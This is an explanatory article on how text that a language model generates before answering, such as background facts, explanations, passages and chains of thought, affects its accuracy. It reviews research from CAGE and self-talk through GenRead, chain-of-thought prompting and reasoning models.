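# Why text that a language model writes for itself can improve its answers, and when it helps or hurts

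## What is generated intermediate context?

Generated intermediate context is text that a language model writes after reading a question and that is part of its input when it answers. It may be a single background fact, an explanation, an encyclopedia-style passage or a chain of reasoning steps. Documents that a search engine fetches and worked examples that a user puts into the prompt do not count, because they come from outside the model. A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing any such text first.

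Researchers have experimented with such text since about 2019, and since 2024 AI companies have trained models to write it routinely. It often makes answers more accurate but sometimes makes them less accurate. Both effects seem odd at first, because writing the text gives the model no new information about the world.

### How a language model answers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Each sampled token, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loop, becomes part of the context for the next one. The probability of a whole text *y* after an input *x* is the product of the single steps:

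$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Intermediate context needs no extra mechanism. Once a model has written a sentence, that sentence affects the probabilities of everything after it, much as if a user had typed it. The model learns these probabilities from large amounts of text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", in the words of *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

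One common way to get an answer from a language model is to have it generate text and then use a program to find the answer in that text. The tokens can be chosen by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so gives the same output each time, or by sampling, which draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the output varies.

The other way works for multiple-choice questions, and here the model writes nothing. A program appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

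$$s(a) = \sum_i \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

The program takes the option with the highest score as the answer. Raw sums favour short options because each additional token lowers the total. For example, an option of three tokens with probability 0.6 each has a total probability of 0.216, so it scores lower than a single token with probability 0.3. A common remedy is to divide the score by the option's length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the main variants. The program can score the full text of each option, or list the options in the prompt under letters and score only the letters.

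*In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that scoring guarantees that no reasoning comes before the answer. Scoring can still be combined with intermediate context if the model writes a text first and the program places it in front of the question, then scores the options as before. The choice between scoring and generation depends partly on the model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in over a hundred languages, scores options for models without instruction training and lets the others generate an answer.

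### One question, four ways

*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a model has to judge the claim "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others." The first two rows of the table give the paper's result. The last two illustrate what an explanation and a chain of thought for the same question could look like.

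| Form | Text before the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | (none) | Yes (wrong) |
| Knowledge statement | The player with the lowest score wins. | No (right) |
| Explanation | Points in golf are strokes, and a good player needs few of them, so a high total is a bad result. | No |
| Chain of thought | A golfer's score is the number of strokes taken. Whoever takes the fewest strokes wins. So each player tries for a lower total than the others. | No |

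The model gave its wrong direct answer a score of 1.00, the highest possible. With seven words in front of the question, it gave the opposite answer, also with a score of 1.00.

A knowledge statement is a short sentence that states a background fact, and whichever model answers the question has to draw the inference. An explanation gives a reason for a particular answer. A chain of thought is a series of steps that lead to the answer. These categories overlap, since a chain of thought usually includes some recalled facts.

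The model that writes the context is the generator, and the model that answers with it is the answerer. In the golf example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote the sentence about the lowest score, and a smaller model tuned for commonsense questions answered. The generator may have stored a fact that the answerer lacks, which the sentence then supplies. It is harder to explain why the context would help when the generator and answerer are the same model.

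### The formula and the puzzle

Write *q* for the question, *a* for an answer and *c* for an intermediate context. If all of a model's probabilities fit together, the law of total probability ties the direct answer to the answers with context:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_c p(a \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q)$$

The probability that the model gives an answer directly should equal the average probability of that answer across every text the model might write first, with each text weighted by its own probability. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, write out this weighted average for background passages. Nobody can sum over all possible passages, so in practice they use a single generated passage instead. A closer approximation is to sample several chains of thought and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable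 Inference* (2023) interprets self-consistency as roughly this averaging.

Now the puzzle. A model computes its context from the question, its own weights and some random numbers. None of these depends on the true answer in any way that the question and the weights do not already capture. Information theory puts this as an equation. If *A* is the true answer, *C* the generated context and *θ* the weights, then

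$$I(A; C \mid q, \theta) = 0$$

The quantity on the left, conditional mutual information, measures how much *C* reveals about *A* to someone who already has *q* and *θ*. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a result of this form for a chain of thought about a pupil's misconception, showing that the chain adds exactly zero information without new observations of the pupil. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) train a model to write short thoughts while it predicts text, and they likewise acknowledge that such thoughts in principle give "no advantage over an optimal language model".

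Even if a model were perfectly consistent, a single generated context could raise or lower the probability it gives an answer. These changes would average to zero, because the probability it gives without writing first would already include any expected gain from writing.

The puzzle does not arise for real models because they compute the left and right sides in separate runs of the network on different inputs, and ordinary training does not force the results to agree. This breaks no rule of probability for text. "Question, answer" and "question, context, answer" are different strings, and a model can give them any probabilities as long as the probabilities of all strings add up to one. The two numbers conflict only when one treats both as estimates of what the answer to the question is.

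*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking a model about the climate of France's capital. The model may do poorly if it answers immediately, but well if it first writes that the capital is Paris. Its training text may contain plenty about French geography and plenty about the weather in Paris, but little that connects the two. The model has all the knowledge it needs stored in its weights (its parametric knowledge), but doesn't use it when answering directly.

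The equation with the zero is true, but it concerns only what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from the question and the weights. A network that runs once per token has limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that processing cannot add information in this classical sense but can greatly increase the information that an observer with limited computing power can use.

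Two recent measurements suggest that the mismatch is real in current systems. A consistent reasoner's expected belief after reasoning equals its belief before reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found widespread violations of this rule, with changes in a model's belief predictable from its initial belief. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven leading models for a probability directly, and also for the probabilities needed to compute it by the law of total probability. These involved hidden facts, such as whether a source was careful, rather than generated texts, but the same law applies. The direct and computed probabilities differed on average by 0.08 to 0.37 in log-odds, or about 2 to 9 percentage points near even odds.

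Potash's other result is the more useful one here. The figure computed from the pieces was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Inconsistency therefore leaves room for an improvement without promising one. (The models reasoned before every answer in this test, including the "direct" ones, so it measures the mismatch that remains after reasoning and says little about answers given at once.)

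### When a gain turns into a loss

Text that a model generates before answering can make its answer more or less likely to be right. In a toy example, a model samples its answer to a yes-or-no question and is right with probability 0.35 when it answers directly. That probability rises to 0.9 after a good knowledge statement and falls to 0.1 after a bad one. The bad statement may be a hallucination (a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact), or it may be true but misleading.

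Suppose 60% of the statements that the model writes are good. Its accuracy with a statement is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

well above the direct answer. If only 20% are good, the same sum gives

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

and the model would have done better to write nothing. With *d* for the accuracy of the direct answer, *g* for accuracy after a good statement and *b* for accuracy after a bad one, the break-even share of good statements is

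$$s^* = \frac{d - b}{g - b} = \frac{0.35 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} \approx 0.31$$

So writing helps here as long as more than 31% of the statements are good. This break-even share is low because direct accuracy is low. If direct accuracy were 0.85 and nothing else changed, the break-even share would be about 94%, because a model that already answers well gains little from a good statement and can lose a lot from a bad one. The break-even share also depends on how much harm a bad statement does. If bad statements had no effect on the answer, *b* would equal *d*, the break-even share would be zero, and writing could never hurt.

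Drawing many statements does not change whether the right option is likelier on average, and it can make the model's answers worse. Suppose the model averages each option's probability over a large number of statements and picks the likelier option. If 60% of the statements are good, the right option's average probability is 0.58, so the model picks it every time. If only 20% are good, that average falls to 0.26 and the model is wrong every time.

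In a real model these numbers are not independent. If a model answers a question badly because it never stored the relevant fact, it will also tend to write bad statements about that question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) interprets its results this way. Thinking helps in the fairly specific case where the model has stored the fact but its quick answer fails to use it, and no amount of further thinking recovers a fact that is missing.

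### Explanation first or answer first

All this assumes that the text comes before the answer, but people who ask a model for reasons often get them afterwards. Before large language models were in use, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built some systems that explained first and others that answered first. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compares the two orders in prompts, calling them explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain.

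With *e* for the explanation, the orders correspond to two ways of splitting the same joint probability:

$$p(e \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, e) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid q)\, p(e \mid q, a)$$

The order matters a good deal for a real model, though the two products would be equal for a consistent one. In the second order, where the answer comes first, a model that generates from left to right has already fixed its answer when it starts the explanation, so its accuracy is that of a direct answer, however good the explanation. The explanation can affect the answer only in the first order, and even then it may not.

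Explanations in a prompt's worked examples can influence the model's answer whether they come before or after the example answers, as Ye and Durrett note, because they are in the input from the start. If a program feeds a finished explanation back to the model and asks again, the explanation becomes intermediate context for the second answer.

### From prompts to reasoning models

Until 2024, most chains of thought came from prompts. A user showed the model a few worked solutions, or added an instruction such as "think step by step", and the model wrote out its own steps. For comparison, experimenters told the model to "immediately generate the answer". *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses both instructions and also tracks where the answer appears in the output. This check is useful because a model may start to reason even when told to answer at once.

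A model prompted to write a chain of thought imitates how people write out solutions. It has not been trained specifically to write chains that lead it to right answers. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful outputs and training makes them more probable. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and drop approaches that weren't working, and that its accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking. Models like o1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are called reasoning models, and the chain is called a reasoning trace.

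OpenAI gave few details of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version of its model, R1-Zero, had no human-written reasoning to copy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it was rewarded only for a correct answer and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that as training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, its results improved, and it began to go back over what it had written, often with a "wait". Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected outputs.

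The formula makes it fairly clear what such training does. If *a\** is the correct answer, the chance that the model earns the reward for correctness is

$$\sum_c p(c \mid q)\, p(a^* \mid q, c)$$

which is the right-hand side of the earlier equation, taken at the correct answer. Reinforcement learning pushes this sum up. It can do so by making useful contexts more probable or by improving the use that the model makes of them. A trace that catches its own error is a further way, because a bad statement early on then no longer means a wrong answer. In the toy case, training would raise the 20% share of good statements, or the 0.1 that follows a bad one. It does not act directly on the left-hand side, the answer given without any context, so there is no reason to expect the two sides to come together.

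Many current systems are hybrids that can answer with or without writing a trace. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* documents Claude models in which this choice is made separately for each request. They may answer a simple factual question directly and write a long trace for a multistep problem. The user's effort setting makes a trace more or less likely, but no setting guarantees one. An experimenter comparing answers with and without intermediate context on such a model therefore has to check which answers came with a trace.

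## How do models write facts and explanations before answering?

Before companies trained models to write reasoning traces, researchers had to build the writing step themselves, which meant getting a suitable text from a model and, if it produced several, choosing which one to use for the answer. Four systems from 2019 to 2022 (CAGE, self-talk, generated knowledge prompting and GenRead) did this in different ways. Their models and scores are long out of date, but their control experiments are still useful because writing and answering were separate steps, so researchers could replace the text passed between them.

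### Explanations learned from people (2019)

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate explanations that people had written. They called the system CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the right option is "have fun".

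Paid workers read each question with its options and correct answer, then wrote a short explanation of why that answer was the most appropriate. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's first GPT model on these examples, meaning they trained it further on them. GPT's input was the question and the options, followed by the words "commonsense says", and it learned to continue with the explanation. The input did not mark the correct answer, so GPT could later write explanations for new questions without being given their answers. For a question about where a man puts his food before a long hike, it wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies".

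CAGE used BERT, a Google model that scores text instead of writing it, to choose the answer. For each option, a program combined the question, GPT's explanation and the option into one sequence. BERT, which the researchers had fine-tuned on sequences of this form, scored each one, and the program picked the option with the highest score. GPT wrote only one explanation per question, so CAGE didn't need a rule for choosing among explanations.

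On the development questions, which researchers keep out of training and use to compare versions of a system, BERT alone got 63.8% right. It got 72.6% with GPT's explanations and 89.8% with the human explanations. The workers who wrote the human explanations knew the correct answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it. BERT got 84.5% right when given the human explanations without the questions. When the researchers used only explanations that shared no word with any option, it got 67.6%. Much of the gain from the human explanations therefore seems to have come from those that revealed the answer.

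GPT's explanations revealed less about the answer. About 43% of them mentioned an option, and only a fifth of those mentioned the option that BERT then chose.

The gain disappeared on a harder version of the test. CommonsenseQA 1.0 had three options per question, while version 1.11, which came out as Rajani and colleagues were finishing their paper, has five. On the version 1.11 test questions, CAGE scored 55.7%, one point below BERT alone (56.7%). The best result, 58.2%, came from a BERT model that was trained with human explanations but given none when it answered.

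The new explanations had no obvious fault. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still chose a different option from "dresser drawers". A model can therefore fail to use an answer that is in its input. It can also be misled by a bad explanation. When the researchers rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%, compared with about 50% for the baseline without explanations.

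The evidence that CAGE's explanations helped comes from only one version of one test. When GPT wrote explanations for two tests it had not been trained on, BERT's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on SWAG and 0.3 points on Story Cloze.

### Self-talk (2020)

CAGE needed thousands of human explanations for a single test, but self-talk, the method in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020), needs none. It takes pretrained language models, mostly versions of GPT-2, and, without training them further, prompts them with half-finished questions to generate background facts.

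The researchers wrote a few question openings for each test, such as "What is the definition of" and "What is the purpose of". A program puts an opening after the text of the test question, and the generator completes it. One test question is about which of two men, Brett and Ian, took longer to find a job after graduation. The generator completed the second opening as "What is the purpose of the internship?" The program then turned this into the start of an answer, "The purpose of the internship is to", and the generator added "help people find jobs". The answerer receives this last sentence, which the researchers call a clarification, but not the generated question.

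The generator samples five questions for each opening and ten answers for each usable question. It uses nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*. The threshold is 0.2 for questions and 0.5 for answers. Values near 0.9 are more common, but the researchers wanted correct facts and found that lower values produced blander text that was closer to the model's training data.

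The answerer then scores each option with each clarification. The score is the loss *L*, which is the length-adjusted log-probability with its sign reversed, taken over the whole text and not only the option. A low loss means that the text is likely under the model. Each option keeps the lowest loss that it gets with any clarification, and the option with the lowest loss wins:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_a \min_c L(q, a, c)$$

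According to the paper's abstract, self-talk brought substantial gains on four of six tests. The main results table compares the best direct system with the best self-talk system, and on some tests the two use different models to answer the questions. On Social IQa, for example, it compares GPT-2 Large with the bigger GPT-2 XL, so part of the difference may come from model size. Another table gives the average change in development accuracy for each source of clarifications. The table below averages those changes again over the eight language models that generated clarifications, in percentage points. The last column is for clarifications from ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts.

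| Test | Subject | Clarifications from language models | Clarifications from ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | causes and effects | +6.7 | +6.9 |
| PIQA | physical tasks | +3.9 | +4.1 |
| MC-TACO | time and duration | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| Social IQa | social situations | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| WinoGrande | which of two names fits a blank | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | general concepts | −3.6 | −3.2 |

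The COPA gain is less impressive than it looks because the development set has only 100 questions. The source mattered little. The smallest generator did about as well as the largest, and a hand-checked database did about as well as either, while the differences between tests were large.

CommonsenseQA is the odd case, where even facts from ConceptNet lowered accuracy. Its questions were built from ConceptNet, and many of the wrong options were chosen because ConceptNet links them to the same concept as the right one. A true fact from ConceptNet can therefore support a wrong option as easily as the right one, which may explain the lower accuracy.

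Shwartz and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate clarifications, from all sources including databases, that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers rated most of them relevant and factually correct, but only about 40% helpful. One clarification, for a question about sharpening a pencil, began "The properties of a you sharpen a pencil" and continued with words to the effect that it will not break, yet it still led the answerer to the right option. The researchers suggest that such sentences may work by adding words that make an option more likely.

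The researchers hand-sorted a sample of the clarifications that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most were irrelevant, ungrammatical, or relevant but not enough to settle the question. GPT-2 XL, for example, responded to a question about how to sit a baby in a restaurant with a remark about the definition of "a good time". Other clarifications were false, repeated the question, or took a word in the wrong sense. In a passage about the spread of Islam, ConceptNet linked "brotherhood" to fraternity houses and from there to alcohol.

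About 12% of the harmful clarifications supported an answer that was arguably just as good as the official one, so not every loss in accuracy was a real mistake. For example, for a question about what people usually feel when falling in love, one source produced "Suffering from unrequited love".

The workers judged about 60% of the clarifications behind corrected answers to be factually correct, compared with 12% of those behind wrong answers. Self-talk could not use this difference, because it selects clarifications only by the loss.

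### Generated knowledge prompting (2021)

Liu and colleagues, who gave the golf example in which one sentence reversed an answer, used worked examples instead of question openings. For each test, they wrote a prompt with an instruction, such as "Generate some knowledge about the input", followed by five questions, each with a knowledge statement, and then the new question. GPT-3 then wrote a knowledge statement for the new question.

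The example statements had to give facts from which to infer the answer, without stating it. For the question of how many wings penguins have, the example was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The researchers' guidelines rule out "Penguins have two wings" because it gives the answer.

GPT-3 usually sampled 20 statements per question. The program put each one in front of the question in turn, and also kept the question with no statement. The answerer, usually a version of Google's T5 model, gave each option a probability in each case, and the program took the option with the highest probability anywhere:

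$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \max_{0 \le m \le M} p(a \mid k_m, q)$$

Here *k*ₘ, for *m* from 1 to *M*, is a statement, and *k*₀ is empty, so the answer rests on one statement or none. One example question asks where a heifer's master lives. Without a statement, T5 gave "slaughter house" a score of 0.89 and "farm house" 0.01. With "The master of a heifer is a farmer" placed before the question, "farm house" scored 0.92 and became T5's answer.

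The gains were large for answering models with no training on the test. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on NumerSense, which asks for missing numbers in everyday statements; from 39.9% to 47.3% on CommonsenseQA; and from 44.9% to 55.0% on QASC, a set of school science questions. Models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on such questions gained less, with increases of 3.6 points on QASC, 2.8 on the true-or-false test CommonsenseQA 2.0, and 0.2 on CommonsenseQA, which is two questions out of 1,221.

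CommonsenseQA also had the most complete set of controls. Each row of the table shows development accuracy with a different kind of text before the question.

| Text before the question | T5, not trained on the test | UnifiedQA, trained on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 85.2 |
| Random sentences from GPT-3 | 21.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3's continuations of the question | 42.5 | 85.3 |
| Self-talk's clarifications, written by GPT-3 | 45.4 | not tested |
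| Knowledge statements | 47.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-3's own answers | 51.8 | 84.9 |

The content of the text mattered for the untrained T5. Random sentences lowered its accuracy almost to the 20% expected from guessing, while sentences on the right topic helped and knowledge statements helped more. The kind of text made no real difference to the trained model, which did as well with random sentences as with knowledge statements.

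The last row is the only case where GPT-3's bare answers helped T5 more than its facts did. This counts against the idea that facts are the best thing to pass on. But on the other tests, and with the trained answerer on CommonsenseQA, facts helped more than bare answers.

In most of these experiments GPT-3 wrote the statements and a much smaller model answered, so the smaller model may have improved because it received knowledge it lacked. That is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-3's accuracy on NumerSense also rose by 9.0 points when it answered with its own statements in front of the question, and it must already have stored whatever it needed. The generator did have to be large. Statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 raised T5's accuracy on NumerSense by 10.5 points, and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version raised it by 5.0. Statements from the two smaller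 versions gave no significant gain.

Whether GPT-3's statements helped more than facts from an outside source depended on how well the source fitted the test. On NumerSense, sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts added only about one point, while GPT-3's statements added more than eight. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, Google's result snippets and GPT-3's statements led to nearly the same accuracy, at 73.3% and 73.0%. On QASC, the researchers could supply the facts from which the questions had been built. With those facts, the untrained T5 scored 76.9% on the development questions, compared with 58.3% with GPT-3's statements, so better generated statements could have raised its score considerably.

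Two experts rated up to 50 statements each from NumerSense and QASC, all of which had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They called 93% of the statements that corrected an answer helpful. The figure for self-talk was 40%, but the raters, tests and definitions differed, and here a statement could count as helpful even if it supported the answer only indirectly. Of the statements that changed a right answer to a wrong one, the experts called 39% harmful but 21% helpful.

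### Confidence and truth

Self-talk and generated knowledge prompting both use the answering model's own scores for the answer options to select which generated text to use. Neither method checks whether the text is true, so a false statement that makes one option look certain is selected over a true statement that makes the right option look only likely.

Suppose a model has four statements for a two-option question. The right option scores 0.7 with each of the three true statements, but the wrong option scores 0.95 with the false one. The highest-score rule therefore picks the wrong option. Averaging would have picked the right one, with a mean score of about 0.54, and so would a majority vote, by three to one.

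In the golf example, the correct answer, "no", barely won. The wrong direct answer was still a candidate, and both scored 1.00 when rounded to two decimal places.

The rule did worst with random sentences. With 20 of them per question, T5's accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 39.9% for the question alone, even though the question alone was always one of the available inputs. The rule uses whichever text gives the most extreme score, so accuracy probably fell because 20 sentences gave many chances for one of them to push a wrong option to the top.

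When the statements were relevant, though, confidence was a fairly good guide. On QASC's development questions, the highest-score rule reached 58.3% accuracy, against 56.3% for averaging the probabilities and 55.9% for multiplying them. This is probably because many statements are harmless but useless, and averaging lets them dilute the good one. Accuracy levelled off at around 20 statements and then began to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra statements may have brought in more noise.

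Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tried choosing the text without considering which option it favoured. *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy* sorted self-talk's question openings by a scale that teachers use, which runs from remembering through understanding to applying, and allowed only clarifications one level below the test question. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, this gave 43.2% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 40.6% when the choice was based on the model's own scores alone. On Social IQa and WinoGrande, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Even the CommonsenseQA difference is smaller than the spread between repeated runs (3.6 points when choosing by score alone), so this is weak evidence that the teachers' scale is better, though it does suggest that the model's scores weren't adding much.

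In *TSGP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reran self-talk on four sizes of GPT-2. Self-talk again scored lower than answering directly on CommonsenseQA, at every size, and again scored higher on Social IQa. Their own system prompts GPT-2 with examples, much as generated knowledge prompting does, but keeps the statement with the strongest statistical link to the question before considering any answer option. With GPT-2 XL, this raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 32.3% to 45.5%. The system changed both the prompt and the selection rule, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

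### Whole passages (2022)

The systems described so far wrote a sentence or two. Yu and colleagues had a model write a short encyclopedia-style passage instead, and tested it on closed-book questions, whose answers usually depend on a single fact. In an earlier attempt, generated passages had lowered BERT's accuracy, but by 2022 the generators were much stronger.

In the basic form of the GenRead method, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, is given a question and the prompt "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question". It writes a single passage by greedy decoding. A second prompt then gives the same model the passage and the question and asks for a short answer.

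The table compares this with answering directly and with giving InstructGPT a retrieved text. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and WebQuestions contains questions from Google's search suggestions. The figures are exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match an accepted answer word for word after minor clean-up. BM25 is an older search method that matches words.

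| Text before the question | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Generated passage | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Google result | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Wikipedia passage found by BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |

The generated passage did about as well as Google's on the first two tests and better on the third. BM25's passages led to worse results than using no passage, so text from a reliable source doesn't help if it is irrelevant.

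The comparison with Google needs some care, because Natural Questions has outdated answers. When asked how many casinos Atlantic City has, systems using Google or GenRead answered nine, which was right at the time, but the dataset's answer was eleven. Exact match also counts answers as wrong for small differences in wording, such as "Geoffrey Palmer" when the accepted answer is "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer".

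Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. Writing a passage is close to what a model does in pretraining, which may give it better access to what it has stored. A generated passage also tends to be easy to use, because the model writes it for the question at hand. For example, one question asked which city had Zeus as its patron god. A retrieved text mentioned that the ancient Olympics took place at a sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, while InstructGPT wrote "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia", which answers the question directly.

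The same directness means that a false passage can lead to a wrong answer. When asked who dies in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, InstructGPT wrote that a monster kills Will Byers, and the system answered "Will Byers" instead of the correct answer, Benny Hammond. In a sample of 100 Natural Questions items, the researchers traced 8 errors to such hallucinations. Another 29 items had outdated or incomplete official answers.

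Generating several passages for one question has limited benefit because the passages tend to repeat each other. The researchers got more variety by changing the examples in the prompt. They grouped question-and-passage pairs from the training data by similar content and took the examples for each new passage from a different group. A 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to answer questions from ten passages at once, scored 71.6% on TriviaQA with these passages, 69.6% with passages from ordinary sampling, and 66.3% with passages from a trained Wikipedia search. On Natural Questions, the Wikipedia passages gave better results, 50.1% to 45.6%, which the researchers attributed mainly to questions whose answers change over time. Giving the model both kinds of passage worked better than either alone.

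Generating text requires no setup, whereas a search system of this kind must first process all of Wikipedia. But generation takes about 3,000 times as much computation per question as search. The researchers estimate that search uses less computation overall after roughly 2,500 questions.

In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a method similar to GenRead, which came out the same year. A model sees a few questions with passages that answer them, recites a passage for a new question, and answers from it. They compare this to asking a student for the tenth decimal of π. A textbook is unlikely to contain the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but it may well give the digits in order, and a student who can recite them can count to the tenth.

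The method takes a majority vote over the answers from 20 recited passages, so a single confident error cannot decide the outcome. On Natural Questions, the score of Codex, an OpenAI model, rose from 31.5% to 35.8%. That was higher than its score with the top BM25 passage (33.2%) but well below the 49.3% it reached with the correct Wikipedia passage.

Sun and colleagues also looked at where the errors came from. On TriviaQA, with Google's UL2 model, for 21% of the questions none of the 20 recited passages contained the answer. For another 20%, at least one of the 20 answers was right but lost the vote. In only 6% did a passage contain the answer without the model ever giving it. Most errors therefore came from what the model recited or how the vote combined the answers, and few from the step of answering from a passage.

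### What became of these methods by 2026

Some later work trained the generator to write more useful statements. Researchers still use generated knowledge prompting as a baseline. *Micro-Act* (2025), a paper on models whose retrieved documents contradict their stored knowledge, includes it as a two-step prompt. The model first lists relevant knowledge without answering, then gets the list back and answers.

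Reasoning models now do something similar without a special prompt. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of closed-book questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out step by step. Reasoning still raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for every model on both sets. In the reasoning traces, the models listed candidate answers and recalled facts related to the question, with few chains of deduction.

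The researchers then, in effect, used generated knowledge prompting with reasoning traces as the source. Working with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they had a language model extract the facts from each trace, and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer. They gave the remaining short list back to Gemini with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the gain in pass@k. This is a cleaner test than CAGE's human explanations were, because the researchers removed statements that gave the answer away. False facts remain a weakness, since traces that contained them were more likely to end in a false answer.

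Frontier models also show this effect. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 and GPT-5 and found that frontier models could recall 10 to 20% of the facts only by thinking first.

A prompt can still improve this kind of recall a little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the question raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same instruction did not improve the results of the study's four reasoning models on mathematics problems. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning had already trained them to reason well about mathematics, but not to make the best use of their written reasoning when recalling facts.

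## Why does writing out steps help?

Language models solve far more mathematics word problems when they write out the steps, even though a problem usually states every number that its answer depends on. There are two main explanations. One is that a network can do only a fixed amount of work in sequence before it has to produce a token, and writing out steps lets it do more. The other is that training text rarely mentions distantly related facts together, and written steps connect them through the facts in between.

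### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in front of each new question. In the ordinary version, each example was a question and its answer. The chain-of-thought version added a written solution between the two. In one example, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three, and the solution shows that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After seeing these solutions, the model wrote one for the new question in the same style.

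On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM and from 15.6% to 46.9% for GPT-3. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions.

Writing out steps didn't improve scores on problems that take a single step. On the easiest set, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without steps, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with them. Small models often did worse when they wrote out steps. A 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and the researchers describe the steps that small models wrote as "fluent but illogical".

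Writing out steps can help even when the prompt contains no worked solutions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT only the question and the words "Let's think step by step". They then fed the question and the model's reasoning back to it, followed by "Therefore, the answer is", for the model to complete. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multistep arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, accuracy was higher still, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

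Some of the direct scores in that paper are low because of how the answer prompt was worded. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, InstructGPT's direct accuracy was 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with another. Its accuracy with steps was 54.8% and 52.3%, respectively, so the apparent gain of 42 points disappeared with the second wording. The gain on MultiArith remained after the same change.

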